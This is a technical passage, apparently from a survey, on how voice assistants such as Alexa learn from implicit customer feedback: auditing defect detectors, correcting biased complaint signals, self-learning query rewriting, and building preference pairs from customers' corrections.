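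The assistant can also alter the feedback more directly, as when Alexa rewrites a misheard request before acting on it. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* that this rewriting can distort later feedback in both directions.

### Auditing a random sample

The most dependable remedy is an audit, where people label a random sample of turns from each version. The sample must include turns the detector did not flag, because checking only flagged turns does not reveal the defects it missed. An audit is reliable only if reviewers can recognise a defect and the sample represents the traffic the engineers care about.

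Audits need to be large. If reviewers label 1,000 turns and find 50 defects, the estimated defect rate is 5%, give or take 1.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4%, engineers would need about 6,700 labelled turns from each version of the assistant.

Counting the defects in a 1,000-turn audit gives a better estimate than applying the correction formula with error rates from the same audit. The formula's margin of error is about 2.7 points, mostly because the false-alarm rate is uncertain. The formula saves labelling only when engineers reuse old error rates, which can be wrong if the assistant has changed since they were measured.

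The detector can still make an audit more precise. One method, PPI++, starts from the audited defect rate and adjusts it if the audited turns happened to contain more or fewer flags than the whole log:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y}_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{log}} - p_{\text{audit}})$$

Here $\bar{y}_{\text{audit}}$ is the share of audited turns that reviewers called defects, and the two $p$ terms are the rates of flagged turns in the log and in the audit. The method uses the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest margin of error, and this value is near zero for a poor detector. For the detector in the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.28, and a very large log adds as much precision as 250 more audited turns. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this kind of estimator more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it was the only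 approach that put the right model ahead, though it estimated the lead at about three times its true size.

Engineers can also make the audit more precise by sampling flagged and unflagged turns separately. If they draw 500 turns at random from each group and weight each group by its share of all traffic, the margin of error falls from 1.4 points to about 1.0, because the flagged turns contain most of the defects.

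### Finding the right component to blame

Even a correctly detected complaint can lead engineers to fix the wrong thing. Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017), in *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, examined 1,000 pairs of similar requests from the logs of a Japanese commercial assistant, most of them spoken. One of the assistant's developers listened to the recordings and traced the cause of each apparent rephrase:

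| Cause | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| No error | 38.7% |
| Speech recognition | 31.7% |
| Language understanding | 17.3% |
| Uninterpretable input, such as background noise | 5.9% |
| Generating the reply | 5.1% |
| Action not supported, or failure of an outside service | 1.3% |

A rule that treated every rephrase as a speech recognition error would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. Many of the pairs without an error were two similar requests, such as turning Wi-Fi on and then off. The study selected pairs with similar spelling, and a stricter selection rule would probably include fewer of these error-free pairs.

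The way customers reword a request can help show whether the assistant made an error and what kind. After a recognition error, 74% replaced some words and only 8% added words. After a correct response, 27% added words. After a language understanding error, 20% left words out, compared with 6% after a recognition error. These patterns overlap too much to classify any single case on their own, but they can help a model that also uses other evidence.

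Amazon built such a model for Alexa, described in *FPI* (Khaziev, Shahid and colleagues, 2022). It predicts whether Alexa handled a request correctly and, if not, which stage failed first. An early mistake doesn't count if a later stage recovered from it. With only the text of the request, the model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% when there are no mistakes, was 21.4%. Adding Alexa's reply raised it to 33.1%, and adding the previous and next turns raised it to 40.3%. Data from the components' own logs, such as confidence scores, then gave a larger gain than those turns had, bringing the score to 51.4%.

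People find this task hard too. A single annotator averaged 57.4%, compared with 53.5% for the best version of the model. Annotators were good at recognising correct responses (91.6%) but bad at spotting failures to recognise or match a name (33.8%), the kind of error that picks the wrong Lyric. To get more reliable labels for about 58,000 sessions, the team had annotators and a group of models label each request independently, and a highly trained annotator settled disagreements. An ordinary audit can therefore measure how often the assistant fails, but finding out why requires more expensive labels.

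Rerunning the request is a more direct test. An engineer can replace the transcript with what the customer really said and change nothing else. If the assistant then finds the right theatre, the recogniser was at fault. This assumes that the other services still respond as they did at the time, which may not be true if a restaurant has since filled up. When rerunning is impractical, engineers can scale the blame each component receives by how likely it is to be responsible, as Hao and colleagues did with complaints about their text assistant. They also discounted praise, giving the memory search only 60% of the credit even when it had found a relevant preference.

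### Customers who say nothing

Some failures rarely lead customers to rephrase. In the Japanese logs, requests for unsupported actions made up only 1.4% of the errors behind rephrases, whereas in an earlier study of an intelligent assistant they made up 14% of errors. Sano and colleagues infer that customers told the assistant can't do something usually give up instead of trying again. The two figures may come from different products, so some of the gap could have another cause. Still, a company that learns only from rephrases will find many more misrecognised words than features its assistant lacks.

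The simplest way to handle silence is to count it as success, as the session rule in the early Alexa work did, but this treats unhappy customers who don't complain as satisfied. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the opposite problem in text chat, where a person may like an answer but never copy it. It sorts cases by whether the person liked the answer and whether they were inclined to react. Only people who liked it and reacted leave a visible signal, and the other three groups look the same in the log. With complaints, the visible group is the customers who were unhappy and said so.

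One remedy is to treat turns that draw no complaint as unlabelled. Engineers train a model to predict the probability that a turn will draw a complaint, then divide that probability by the share of defects that customers complain about. If 2% of turns draw a complaint and customers complain about 40% of defects, the true defect rate is 5%. Engineers have to get the share from an audit, and the method assumes it is the same for every kind of request.

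Assuming that customers complain about every kind of failure at the same rate can badly distort the estimates. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 music requests and 1,000 bookings and gets 100 of each wrong. Customers complain about half of the music failures but only a tenth of the booking failures, because it is easier to phone the restaurant. The log contains 50 complaints about music and 10 about bookings. The average complaint rate is 30%, and dividing by it gives 167 music failures and 33 booking failures. Music looks five times as unreliable as bookings, although the assistant fails equally often at both.

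Weighting fixes this by giving each complaint a weight of one divided by the probability that a customer would complain about such a failure:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

The sum runs over the complaints, $n$ is the number of turns, and $\pi_i$ is the probability for complaint $i$. Each music complaint counts as 2 failures and each booking complaint as 10, so the estimate is 100 failures of each kind, which is correct.

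The method assumes that the complaints are genuine, that engineers know the complaint probabilities, and that none of these probabilities is zero. It can't estimate a type of failure that nobody ever complains about, because there are no complaints to weight. Low probabilities also make the estimate unstable. For example, two extra booking complaints would add 20 estimated failures. Engineers can estimate the probabilities by auditing silent sessions or asking random customers for a rating. The audit is safer because customers who give a rating may differ from those who don't.

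According to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, methods for unlabelled data and methods that correct for unrepresentative data both have difficulty when silence is ambiguous and the people who react are not a random group. Methods for unlabelled data often assume that the labelled part is representative, while the correction methods need explicit labels. Voice assistant logs have both problems, so both approaches need some human labels.

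### Requiring agreement or discarding unclear turns

For training, engineers may prefer a small set of reliable labels to a large set of doubtful ones. They can keep a turn only if two signals flag it, for example if the customer both interrupts and rephrases. Suppose each signal catches 80% of defects and wrongly flags 10% of good turns. If their mistakes are independent, both flag 64% of defects and only 1% of good turns. Of the turns that both flag, 77% are defects, compared with 30% when using one signal.

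Errors in the two signals are often not independent. A noisy kitchen can cause a false interruption and also make the customer repeat a request that the assistant had already handled. If both signals are always wrong in the same cases, requiring them to agree doesn't remove any errors.

Alternatively, engineers can keep only the turns a model is sure about. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) does this for Alexa's language understanding. A model predicts which requests will fail, and raising its probability threshold leaves mainly repeated failures that affect many customers. Engineers who discard the rest are assuming that the unclear turns contain much the same problems as the clear ones. The assistant is likely to do worse on rare requests and for customers who complain politely or hesitantly. Engineers can keep more of the data by using training methods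 that tolerate some wrong labels.

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tested the agreement rule on real speech. Paid crowd workers phoned a system that gave information on about 150 restaurants in Cambridge, England. Each worker had a task, such as finding an expensive English restaurant and getting its phone number and address. After the call, workers said whether they had found everything they wanted. Some forgot to ask for the address and still reported success. One version of the system learned only from calls in which the worker's answer matched a check of the assigned task.

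This version needed about 700 calls to collect 500 usable ones, and it was the weakest of the four compared. Late in training, workers rated 85.0% of its calls successful, compared with 90.7% for a version that learned from every rating. The rule discarded all the calls in which a worker reported success without finishing the task, and Su and colleagues suggest that losing those calls may explain the lower success rate. A company couldn't apply the rule to ordinary customers, because it doesn't know in advance what they want.

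### Asking for a rating only when unsure

The study's main proposal was a reward model that estimates how likely each call is to have succeeded and asks the caller only when it is unsure. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network turns the call into a list of 64 numbers. It learned to do this from 8,565 earlier calls by compressing and reconstructing them, which required no ratings.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that produces both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, compares the new call with calls that already have ratings.
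3. If the estimated chance of success lies between 15% and 85%, the system asks the caller for a rating and adds the answer to its data. Otherwise it uses its own prediction. During the first 50 calls the range is wider, so it asks more often.
4. The policy receives 20 points for a success and nothing for a failure, minus one point per turn.

The Gaussian process measures how strongly the outcomes of two calls $d$ and $d'$ should be related:

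$$k(d,d') = a^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d-d'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right) + \sigma_n^2\,\mathbf{1}[d=d']$$

The first term is large for similar calls, and $\ell$ sets how quickly it shrinks as the calls become less alike. The second term is the noise in each individual rating. If nine similar calls have good ratings and one has a bad rating, the model can treat the bad rating as noise, perhaps from a careless caller.

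The researchers trained three policies on 850 calls each, and the system asked for a rating on only 454 of these 2,550 calls (18%). Between the 500th and the 850th call, workers rated 90.9% of its calls successful, compared with 87.1% for the version that used every rating as given. Up to the 500th call, the difference was not statistically significant.

The reward model was confident enough about 2,096 calls that the system did not ask about them. Workers considered 204 of these calls failures, but the model correctly classified only 52% of those failures. The policy therefore received a success reward for roughly 100 calls that had failed in the caller's view. A system that asks only when the model is unsure cannot discover these mistakes. Engineers could have it ask after a small random share of the other calls too, which would provide the random sample needed to estimate the overall failure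 rate.

The callers were also paid to answer, whereas ordinary customers may ignore the question or find it annoying. If unhappy customers hang up without answering, the ratings will be too favourable for the kinds of conversation where accurate ratings matter most for training.

### Customers whose signals are noisier

Speech recognisers tend to make more mistakes with voices that are rare in their training data, which may include those of children, older people, and people with certain accents or speech impairments. As a result, both of the detector's error rates can differ between groups.

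*τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested voice agents with simulated callers who gave details such as names and phone numbers. When the callers mispronounced words, the agents' success rate fell by only 0.5 points, but the share of calls in which an agent asked for a spelling rose by 24 points, and calls took 26 seconds longer. A detector that treats repetition as a sign of failure would mark many of these successful calls as defects.

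Suppose three groups of customers all experience defects in 5% of turns, and engineers correct everyone's flagged rate using the usual 80% and 10%:

| Group | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged | Corrected with the usual rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers the detector suits | 80% | 10% | 13.5% | 5.0% |
| Customers who often have to repeat or spell words | 80% | 20% | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| Customers whose complaints the recogniser mishears | 40% | 10% | 11.5% | 2.1% |

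Customers whom the recogniser often mishears are the easiest to overlook, because it may also mishear them when they say "no, that's wrong". The customers it serves worst can therefore seem the most satisfied, and an assistant trained on these labels will learn little from its failures with them.

Measuring the rates for each group solves this in principle, but a random audit finds few examples from small groups. A group that produces 2% of traffic would contribute about 20 turns to a 1,000-turn audit, including perhaps one defect. Engineers would have to sample such groups more heavily, but they usually don't know a customer's accent or disability. Volunteers can supply this information, though they may not be typical of their group. The recogniser's confidence score is a rough substitute that needs no personal details, but it can be high even when the transcription is wrong.

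### Deleted and withheld conversations

Privacy settings also affect whose conversations are in the sample. Customers who turn off Google's Home History setting, for example, may worry more about privacy and may use the assistant for different things. Engineers can give more weight to similar customers who left it on, but this corrects the sample only if the two groups have the same problems, and checking that would require the missing logs.

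Deletion can also bias the sample, since customers may delete a conversation because it went wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations contain a defect. If customers delete a fifth of those and 2% of the others, 400 defects remain among 9,710 conversations, and the defect rate appears to fall from 5% to 4.1% even though the assistant hasn't improved. Where its privacy terms allow, a company can watch for this by counting deletions for each version of the assistant, without keeping what customers said.

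Amazon keeps the text linked to a thumbs-down, which has the opposite effect because those complaints remain after a deletion removes the rest of the evidence.

If a customer has chosen not to save recordings, Amazon's reviewers can audit only the transcript, which is kept for 30 days. They can guess that the recogniser made a mistake if the transcript reads "a table for four near the lyrics", but they can't tell when a plausible name is wrong.

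## Rewriting misheard requests from customers' own rephrasings

A customer who hears that Alexa can't find the artist "maj and dragons" may try again with "play imagine dragons". If many customers do this, the log contains both the mistake and its correction, and nobody has to label either. Amazon built a system for Alexa that learns from these rephrasings and published a series of papers about it between 2019 and 2023. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* calls the approach self-learning. Amazon's system is the best-documented case of a voice assistant learning from implicit feedback in everyday use.

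The system sits between speech recognition and language understanding. When the recogniser outputs "play maj and dragons", the system passes on "play imagine dragons". It does not retrain any of the assistant's other models, so the recogniser will keep making the same mistake, but the customer will hear the right band. Rewriting can also repair language understanding errors and customers' own mistakes. For example, if a customer gets a radio station's frequency wrong, the system changes "play island ninety point five" to "play island ninety eight point five".

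Alexa rewrote requests without asking customers to confirm, because Ponnusamy and colleagues thought the question itself would annoy them. But a bad rewrite can spoil a request that would have worked, and the customer can't tell why.

### Finding rewrites in three months of logs

The original method has six steps:

1. Collect three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and cut them into sessions with gaps of at most 45 seconds. Delete any "stop" or "cancel" that comes before the end of a session.
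2. Replace each request with its interpretation (its domain, intent and slots), so that requests with different wording but the same interpretation count together.
3. Add an ending to each session: failure if it closed with a "stop" or an unresolved error, and success otherwise.
4. Count how often each interpretation leads to every other interpretation and to each ending, and turn the counts into probabilities.
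5. For each interpretation, look for another one that customers move on to and that brings more of them to a success.
6. Turn the chosen interpretation back into words, and store the original request and its rewrite as a pair in a lookup table.

Steps 4 and 5 treat a session as a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current state. Success and failure are absorbing states, which means that a session stays there once it arrives. For a starting interpretation $s$ and a possible replacement $t$, the method computes:

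$$\pi(s \to t) = P(\text{success}\mid t)\; N_{s,t}, \qquad N = I + Q + Q^2 + \cdots = (I-Q)^{-1}$$

The matrix $Q$ contains the probabilities of moving from one interpretation to another in one step, $Q^2$ the probabilities of doing so in two steps, and so on. $N_{s,t}$ is the average number of times that a session starting at $s$ visits $t$. So $\pi(s \to t)$ is the probability that a session starting at $s$ ends in success straight after $t$. The method accepts $t$ as a rewrite if

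$$\pi(s \to t) > P(\text{success}\mid s)$$

and if several candidates pass, it takes the one with the highest value.

As an invented example, suppose "play maj and dragons" succeeds 10% of the time and fails 50% of the time. In the other 40%, customers then say "play imagine dragons", which succeeds 90% of the time. The probability of reaching success through the second request is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. This is higher than the original request's 0.10, so the method accepts the rewrite.

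The infinite sum matters when customers repeat a request before rewording it. In an example from Ponnusamy and colleagues, Alexa hears "despicable me" as "stickable me". A quarter of the time the next request gets the same wrong interpretation, a quarter of the time the session fails, and half of the time the customer tries another wording that leads to "play despicable me", which always works. The chances are the same after each repeat, so the probability of success through the rewrite is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25² × 0.5 and so on, which comes to 2/3. The original request never succeeds directly, so the system prefers the rewrite. This example uses only three sessions, and the production system required more customers and interactions before it used a probability.

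If everyone who says "play maj and dragons" wants Imagine Dragons, the rewrite in the first example should succeed about 90% of the time. The 0.36 is lower because the rule counts only successes by customers who rephrased the request themselves. If the original request had succeeded 40% of the time and failed only 20%, the rule would have rejected the same rewrite, since 0.36 is less than 0.40. That caution is reasonable because the customers who did not rephrase may have wanted something else.

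The logs contained about a million interpretations, far too many to invert the full matrix. But customers rarely try more than a few times. For about 97% of interpretations, sessions ended within roughly five steps, so the software searched only that far and solved a small matrix for each interpretation. It repeated this every day. During a conversation, Alexa only had to look up the request in the table, which added very little delay.

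### What the rewrites achieved

Before the launch, annotators checked 5,679 of the rewrites and judged 93.4% of them accurate. Ponnusamy and colleagues also trained a neural network on pairs of failed requests and successful rephrases, but it was right only 55.2% of the time on the same requests. The network could attempt a rewrite for any request, including ones nobody had rephrased, but it couldn't detect when a request needed no rewriting. The Markov method leaves a request unchanged if it finds no better alternative.

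In a live test that ran for over two weeks, the rewrites reduced the defect rate by more than 30% compared with no rewriting. Three months after the release, the team found 11.8 rewrites that did significantly better than leaving the request unchanged for every one that did significantly worse. This win/loss ratio counts each distinct rewrite once, regardless of how common the request is.

In these tests, a machine-learning model decided which turns were defects. In *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, Liu, Guo and colleagues later compared such a detector with human annotators on 20,000 turns. Rewriting reduced defects by 19.8% according to the detector's labels and by 17.1% according to the annotators'. The annotators' figure is a simple average over eight domains. Averaged the same way, the detector's figure is about 18.0%, so the disagreement may be smaller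 than it looks. The detector also did not always give the higher figure. For music, its labels showed a reduction of 12.5%, compared with 14.2% from the annotators'.

The 30% figure also applies only to requests that Alexa rewrote. During six weeks that Liu and colleagues examined, Alexa used several rewriting methods together and rewrote 5.2% to 5.3% of requests. Defects in those rewritten requests were about 18% lower than in a comparison group.

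### Rewrites that made things worse

Some of the bad rewrites came from customers who had settled for something else. Alexa learned to turn "play carter five by lil wayne" into "play carter four by lil wayne", probably because the newer album was unavailable for part of the period and customers asked for the older one instead. In the log, this looks the same as a successful repair. In other cases, customers tried so many things that the only request they had in common was vague, and "play swaggy playlist" became "shuffle my songs".

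A filter removes rewrites that do worse than the original request. It compares the defect rates of the two with a Z-test, a standard test of whether two proportions differ by more than chance would explain. The filter ran every four hours because the daily search for rewrites reacted too slowly when a missing album became available (Ponnusamy et al., 2021).

In one of the paper's examples, Alexa shortened "play walk hard by dewey cox" to "play walk hard". The original had failed in 6 of 8 cases and the rewrite in 8 of 24. The filter kept the rewrite because nothing suggested that it was worse. The evidence that it was better is weaker than the paper implies, since the p-value is about 0.02 and the team's threshold was 0.01. A filter that removes rewrites only on strong evidence will keep most rare ones, whether they are good or bad.

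To judge rare rewrites, the team added a model that pools data from requests that Alexa interprets the same way. "Play the a. b. c. song" had occurred only once as a rewrite of "play a. b. c.", but Alexa interpreted it the same way as "play the song a. b. c.", which had occurred about 3,000 times. The model predicted a defect rate of 32.8% for the rare rewrite, compared with 78.5% for the original. It also predicted that shortening "play happier by d. j. marshmello" to "play happier" would raise the defect rate from 30.9% to 60.5%.

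This model still missed most of the bad rewrites. Annotators agreed with 113 of 152 removals (74.3%). From a separate sample, Ponnusamy and colleagues estimated that 6.4% of distinct rewrites were bad and that the model removed 12.9% of these. They note that the 74.3% and 12.9% figures would both be higher if each rewrite were weighted by its traffic.

### A working rewrite can hide the need for it

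Once a rewrite goes live, it changes the logs the system learns from. Suppose the log records only the original request. The recogniser writes "play maj and dragons", Alexa swaps in "play imagine dragons", the band plays, and the customer says nothing more. The log then shows "play maj and dragons" as a successful request. After enough sessions like this, the original request appears to work on its own, so the system drops the rewrite and the defects return. Ponnusamy and colleagues analysed this feedback loop in 2022.

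The earlier numbers show roughly how quickly this could happen. Let $x$ be the share of "play maj and dragons" sessions in the log that Alexa rewrote. The original request appears to succeed at a rate of $0.1(1-x) + 0.9x$, while the success rate of the path through the customer's own rephrase falls to $0.36(1-x)$. The original overtakes the rewrite once $x$ passes about 22%, which takes about three weeks if the log covers 90 days and traffic is steady. The misleading sessions stay in the log until they are 90 days old, so customers would go without the rewrite for about ten weeks before the system learned it again.

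An obvious fix is to count the rewrite as the customer's own next step, as if everyone who said "play maj and dragons" had gone on to say "play imagine dragons". This preserves good rewrites, but also bad ones. Suppose the missing Lil Wayne album has arrived and "play carter five" would now succeed 95% of the time, but Alexa still sends everyone to the older album, which 60% of them accept. In the log, the original request never succeeds by itself, and customers always move on to the rewrite, which has a value of 0.6. The rule keeps the rewrite because it compares 0.6 with 0 instead of 0.95.

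The self-aware method from 2022 combines the two ways of counting. For each rewrite, it uses the record of successes and failures to decide how far to treat the rewrite as a separate step. It represents the success rates of the rewrite and the original request with beta distributions, which capture both the likely rate and its uncertainty. Some randomness in the counting lets the decision change as new evidence arrives. If a rewrite succeeded in 90 of 100 cases and the original in 2 of 20, a method like this should credit the success to the rewrite and keep it. If the original later succeeded in 18 of 20 cases and the rewrite in 60 of 100, it should leave the original unchanged.

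In an offline test, the self-aware method improved PR-AUC by 27.45%. PR-AUC summarises how accurate the rewrites remain as the system attempts more of them. In live tests, defects fell by 22.73% to 31.22% depending on the language, with the largest drop in French. Liu and colleagues report the same range and say their live experiments compared traffic with and without rewrites. The live figures are therefore good evidence for rewriting in general, but the offline score is better evidence of what the correction added.

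If Alexa rewrites a request every time, engineers can't measure how well the original would work today. In the experiments that Liu and colleagues describe, Alexa left the request unchanged in 2% of the cases where it would otherwise have rewritten it. This gives a few customers a worse answer, but it lets engineers continuously compare results with and without rewriting.

Liu and colleagues also describe a faster safeguard called Thompson sampling. For each request, Alexa can use the original wording, use a proposed rewrite or ask a question such as "Did you mean play *Staring at the Sun*?" Each option starts with a beta distribution that treats every success rate as equally likely. Alexa draws a random success rate from each distribution and uses the option with the highest draw. If the detector finds no defect in the turn, that option's distribution shifts towards higher success rates.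 Otherwise, it shifts towards lower ones. Options with little data have widely spread distributions, so Alexa occasionally tries them. If an option keeps failing, Alexa soon stops using it. The safeguard can react to a new hit song within hours, but a systematic error in the detector would steer it towards the wrong option.

### Rewrites for one customer

A shared rewrite table works badly when the right rewrite depends on who is asking. "Play Fearless" might mean Taylor Swift's song or Pink Floyd's. If most customers want Swift's, a shared rewrite gives the rest the wrong song.

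*Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (Roshan-Ghias, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2020) instead used each customer's own history. If the recogniser writes "launch room on", and the customer has never successfully controlled a "launch room" but often turns on the laundry room, the likely repair is "laundry room on". The researchers collected four weeks of successful smart-home requests for each customer. They tested their models on cases from the following week in which a request failed and the next one succeeded, and counted a rewrite as correct if it matched the second request.

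The best model read the recogniser's five most likely transcripts together with the customer's history. When the researchers set it so that 90% of its rewrites were correct, it found 42.0% of the possible repairs, compared with 28.4% with only the top transcript. A version without the history never reached 90% accuracy, because the transcripts alone don't show, for example, whether a customer has a laundry room.

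A simpler model, which could only pick a past request from the history, sometimes picked the opposite of what the customer wanted. For example, a customer trying to turn the bedroom light off could get "turn on bedroom" if that request was in the history. The best model could copy "turn off" from the transcript and "bedroom" from the history. All these results come from stored logs. Some customers had changed their minds between the two requests, so even a perfect rewriter would have scored below 100%.

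Liu and colleagues describe a later Alexa rewriter that searches both shared and personal histories for similar successful requests, and uses the personal result if both score highly enough. This rewriter reduced defects by 13% in live tests. A third rewriter generated new text for requests that no customer had worded successfully before.

### Requests that depend on earlier turns

In the restaurant conversation, a customer responds to a search near the wrong place with "No, the Lyric theatre". The Markov method could not do much with this correction, because a rewrite has to replace the whole request and the correction does not mention a table, a day or a party of four. The repair has to combine the correction with the earlier turn.

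*Improving Contextual Query Rewrite for Conversational AI Agents through User-preference Feedback Learning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) covers Alexa requests that depend on an earlier request. In one example, a customer turns on the guest bedroom light and then says "one hundred percent brightness". The rewriter should produce "Set the guest bedroom light to one hundred percent brightness". A lookup table can't do this because the same words need different rewrites in different homes.

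The team started with FLAN-T5-Large, a language model from Google, and trained it in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on two million real conversations. Half came with a correct rewrite. For the other half the correct output was "NULL", meaning that Alexa should leave the request alone.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote several candidate rewrites for each conversation, and a reward model scored them. From the results the team chose 400,000 conversations, each with one preferred and one non-preferred rewrite.
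3. They trained the model further on this feedback, using six different methods.

The simplest method, expert iteration, trains the model to imitate only the highest-scoring rewrite. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model generate new rewrites and reinforces those with high scores. DPO skips reinforcement learning and trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred rewrite relative to the other one, measuring both changes against its earlier version.

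The team's own variant, Dynamic DPO, gradually reduces the influence of that earlier version. The earlier version has full weight for the first $C$ training steps and a weight of $C/n$ at step $n$ after that. The team reasoned that the comparison becomes less useful as the new model moves away from the earlier one. Dynamic DPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred rewrites throughout, and towards the end it does only this.

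The last two methods put the feedback into the text. One adds an instruction to write a good or bad rewrite, and the other has the model write a preferred and a non-preferred rewrite together.

The team tested on 20,000 human-annotated conversations. The table shows changes relative to the model after the first stage. Accuracy covers only the 20% of requests that the model was most confident about rewriting.

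| Training method | Rewrite accuracy | Rewrites that omit a key word | Tokens processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | +2.56% | −8.48% | 6,200 |
| PPO | +0.9% | −1.06% | 310 |
| DPO | +4.51% | −14.1% | 2,140 |
| Dynamic DPO | +6.62% | −18.4% | 1,190 |
| Instruction to write a good or bad rewrite | −22.0% | +55.1% | 6,170 |
| Writing both rewrites together | −17.3% | −37.1% | 6,250 |

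Sun and colleagues suggest that the last two methods did badly because a good rewrite and a bad one can differ by a single word, as in "Set light to green" and "Set bedroom light to green". A model that learns to write both may confuse them. PPO gained little even though it was by far the slowest to train.

Dynamic DPO gave the most accurate rewrites, but its advantage over ordinary DPO may not come from the fading comparison, since it also had the extra imitation training. It improved the decision about whether to rewrite by only 0.36%, less than DPO (1.18%) or expert iteration (1.43%). The paper gives no absolute scores, so a relative gain of 6.62% could mean a rise in accuracy from 50% to 53.3% or from 80% to 85.3%.

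Despite the paper's title, its link to customers' preferences is indirect, because customers did not rate the rewrites. The reward model was trained on human annotations and hand-written rules, so a "preferred" rewrite is one that the model scored highly. In the experiment, several training methods improved a contextual rewriter on annotated conversations, but the results include no live test.

### Rewriting alongside large language models

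Sun and colleagues argued in 2023 that rewriting would still be useful as assistants adopted large language models. Running such a model for every customer was slow and expensive, the models still lost track of details from earlier turns, and a separate rewriter was easier to adapt to different customers. They also expected rewriting to help when several language models share a conversation, because a complete request gives the next model the context it needs. *Unified contextual query rewriting* (Zhou, Hao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a single model for repairing errors and filling in missing context.

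Alexa+ has since weakened the cost argument, although its engineers are still concerned about speed. A language model that receives the whole conversation can often work out "one hundred percent brightness" without a separate rewriter. It may still need help with misheard names, especially those a household gives its lights and rooms.

These papers describe Alexa's older chain of components, so they don't show whether Alexa+ uses a rewriter of this kind. Liu and colleagues discuss large language models only as a possible future improvement to their system.

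The rephrases can also train the models that made the mistakes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a customer says "play it will rain" quickly and the recogniser transcribes it as "play evil rain". The customer repeats the request, stressing "it will", and the song plays. Because the two transcripts sound alike and the second one worked, a separate model can attribute the error to the recogniser and save the first recording and its wrong transcript as an example for retraining. Retraining might also stop the recogniser from confusing "it will" with "evil" in other requests, whereas a rewrite fixes only the request in the table.

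## Building preference pairs from customers' corrections

Engineers can change how the assistant responds by turning customers' corrections into preference pairs, whereas rewriting a misheard request leaves the assistant's behaviour unchanged. Each pair needs two responses, but the log contains only one of them.

Suppose the town in the restaurant conversation has a bar and a theatre that are both called the Lyric, and the assistant searched near the bar. Once the customer says "No, the Lyric theatre", that search becomes the rejected response. The preferred response has to rely on the opening request alone, because that is all the assistant will have when the next customer asks. Engineers can use the correction to find a better response, but they must remove the correction from the finished pair's context.

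Researchers working on text chatbots have tried four ways around the problem. The table applies each of them to the Lyric.

| Method | Preferred response | Rejected response | What it would teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the assistant's next reply | "Sorry, here are some restaurants near the Lyric theatre" | The search near the bar | Choose the theatre, and perhaps apologise before anything has gone wrong |
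| Regenerate the response with the correction in view | A search near the theatre, or "Do you mean the Lyric theatre?" | The search near the bar | Choose the theatre, or ask when a name fits several places |
| Sample a fresh response | Whatever the current assistant does, possibly another search near the bar | The search near the bar | Avoid that search, if the fresh response is any better |
| Compare the model's predictions with and without the follow-up | None needed | None needed | Make "bar" less likely at that point in the search, and leave the rest alone |

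All four methods assume that the error was in the response. If the customer had said "the Lyric theatre" the first time and the speech recogniser had dropped "theatre", each method would train the language model to guess a word it never received.

### Reusing the assistant's second attempt

The log already contains the assistant's second attempt, and the customer's next turn gives some evidence of whether it worked. An apology in that attempt makes no sense as an answer to the opening request, so engineers would have to cut it or build the pair from the two calls to the search service.

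Clear cases are rare, at least in text. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used WildFeedback, a set of real ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled people's satisfaction. It kept 491 of 88,920 conversations, those in which a reply caused dissatisfaction and a revised reply then satisfied the person, and trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on these pairs. On WildBench, where an AI judge grades responses to difficult requests from real people, the smaller model's score went from 48.7 to 49.1 and the larger one's from 55.1 to 54.9. With so few pairs, this is a weak test of training on a large log.

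Second attempts also often fail. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare a chatbot's first reply with the one it gave after a complaint. When the reward model's input included the complaint, the second reply scored higher in 58% of the LMSYS cases and 74% of the WildChat cases. Engineers should therefore reuse a second attempt only if the customer seems to have accepted it.

### Regenerating the response with the correction in view

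A language model can also write the missing response after reading the correction. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, did this with WildChat, where they found that 26.5% of people's messages were new attempts at a request with some feedback on the last reply. Their method has four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, revises the unsatisfactory reply in light of the person's follow-up.
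2. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original becomes the rejected one.
3. A reward model scores both, and the researchers discard the pair if the revision scores lower. A second filter removes other low-quality pairs.
4. They train Llama on the remaining pairs with DPO.

To find out what the follow-ups contributed, they trained another copy on preferred responses that Llama wrote from scratch, without access to the original reply or the feedback. An AI judge then compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations held back from training. The untrained model won 32.5% of the comparisons, the model trained on responses from scratch won 46.3%, and the model trained on guided revisions won 52.0%. Training without the feedback therefore produced most of the gain. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers to general instructions with those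 of a reference model, the two trained models scored almost the same, at 35.2% and 34.7% after a correction for length.

The filters mattered more than the follow-ups. Without the filters, about 90% of the gain on the held-back conversations and about 80% of the gain on standard benchmarks disappeared.

The study may understate the value of feedback. The researchers did not want to train on ChatGPT's writing, so they kept people's messages but had Llama write new replies. A person's complaint could therefore be about something the new reply never did. A voice assistant's own logs would not have this problem unless engineers replayed old requests through a newer version.

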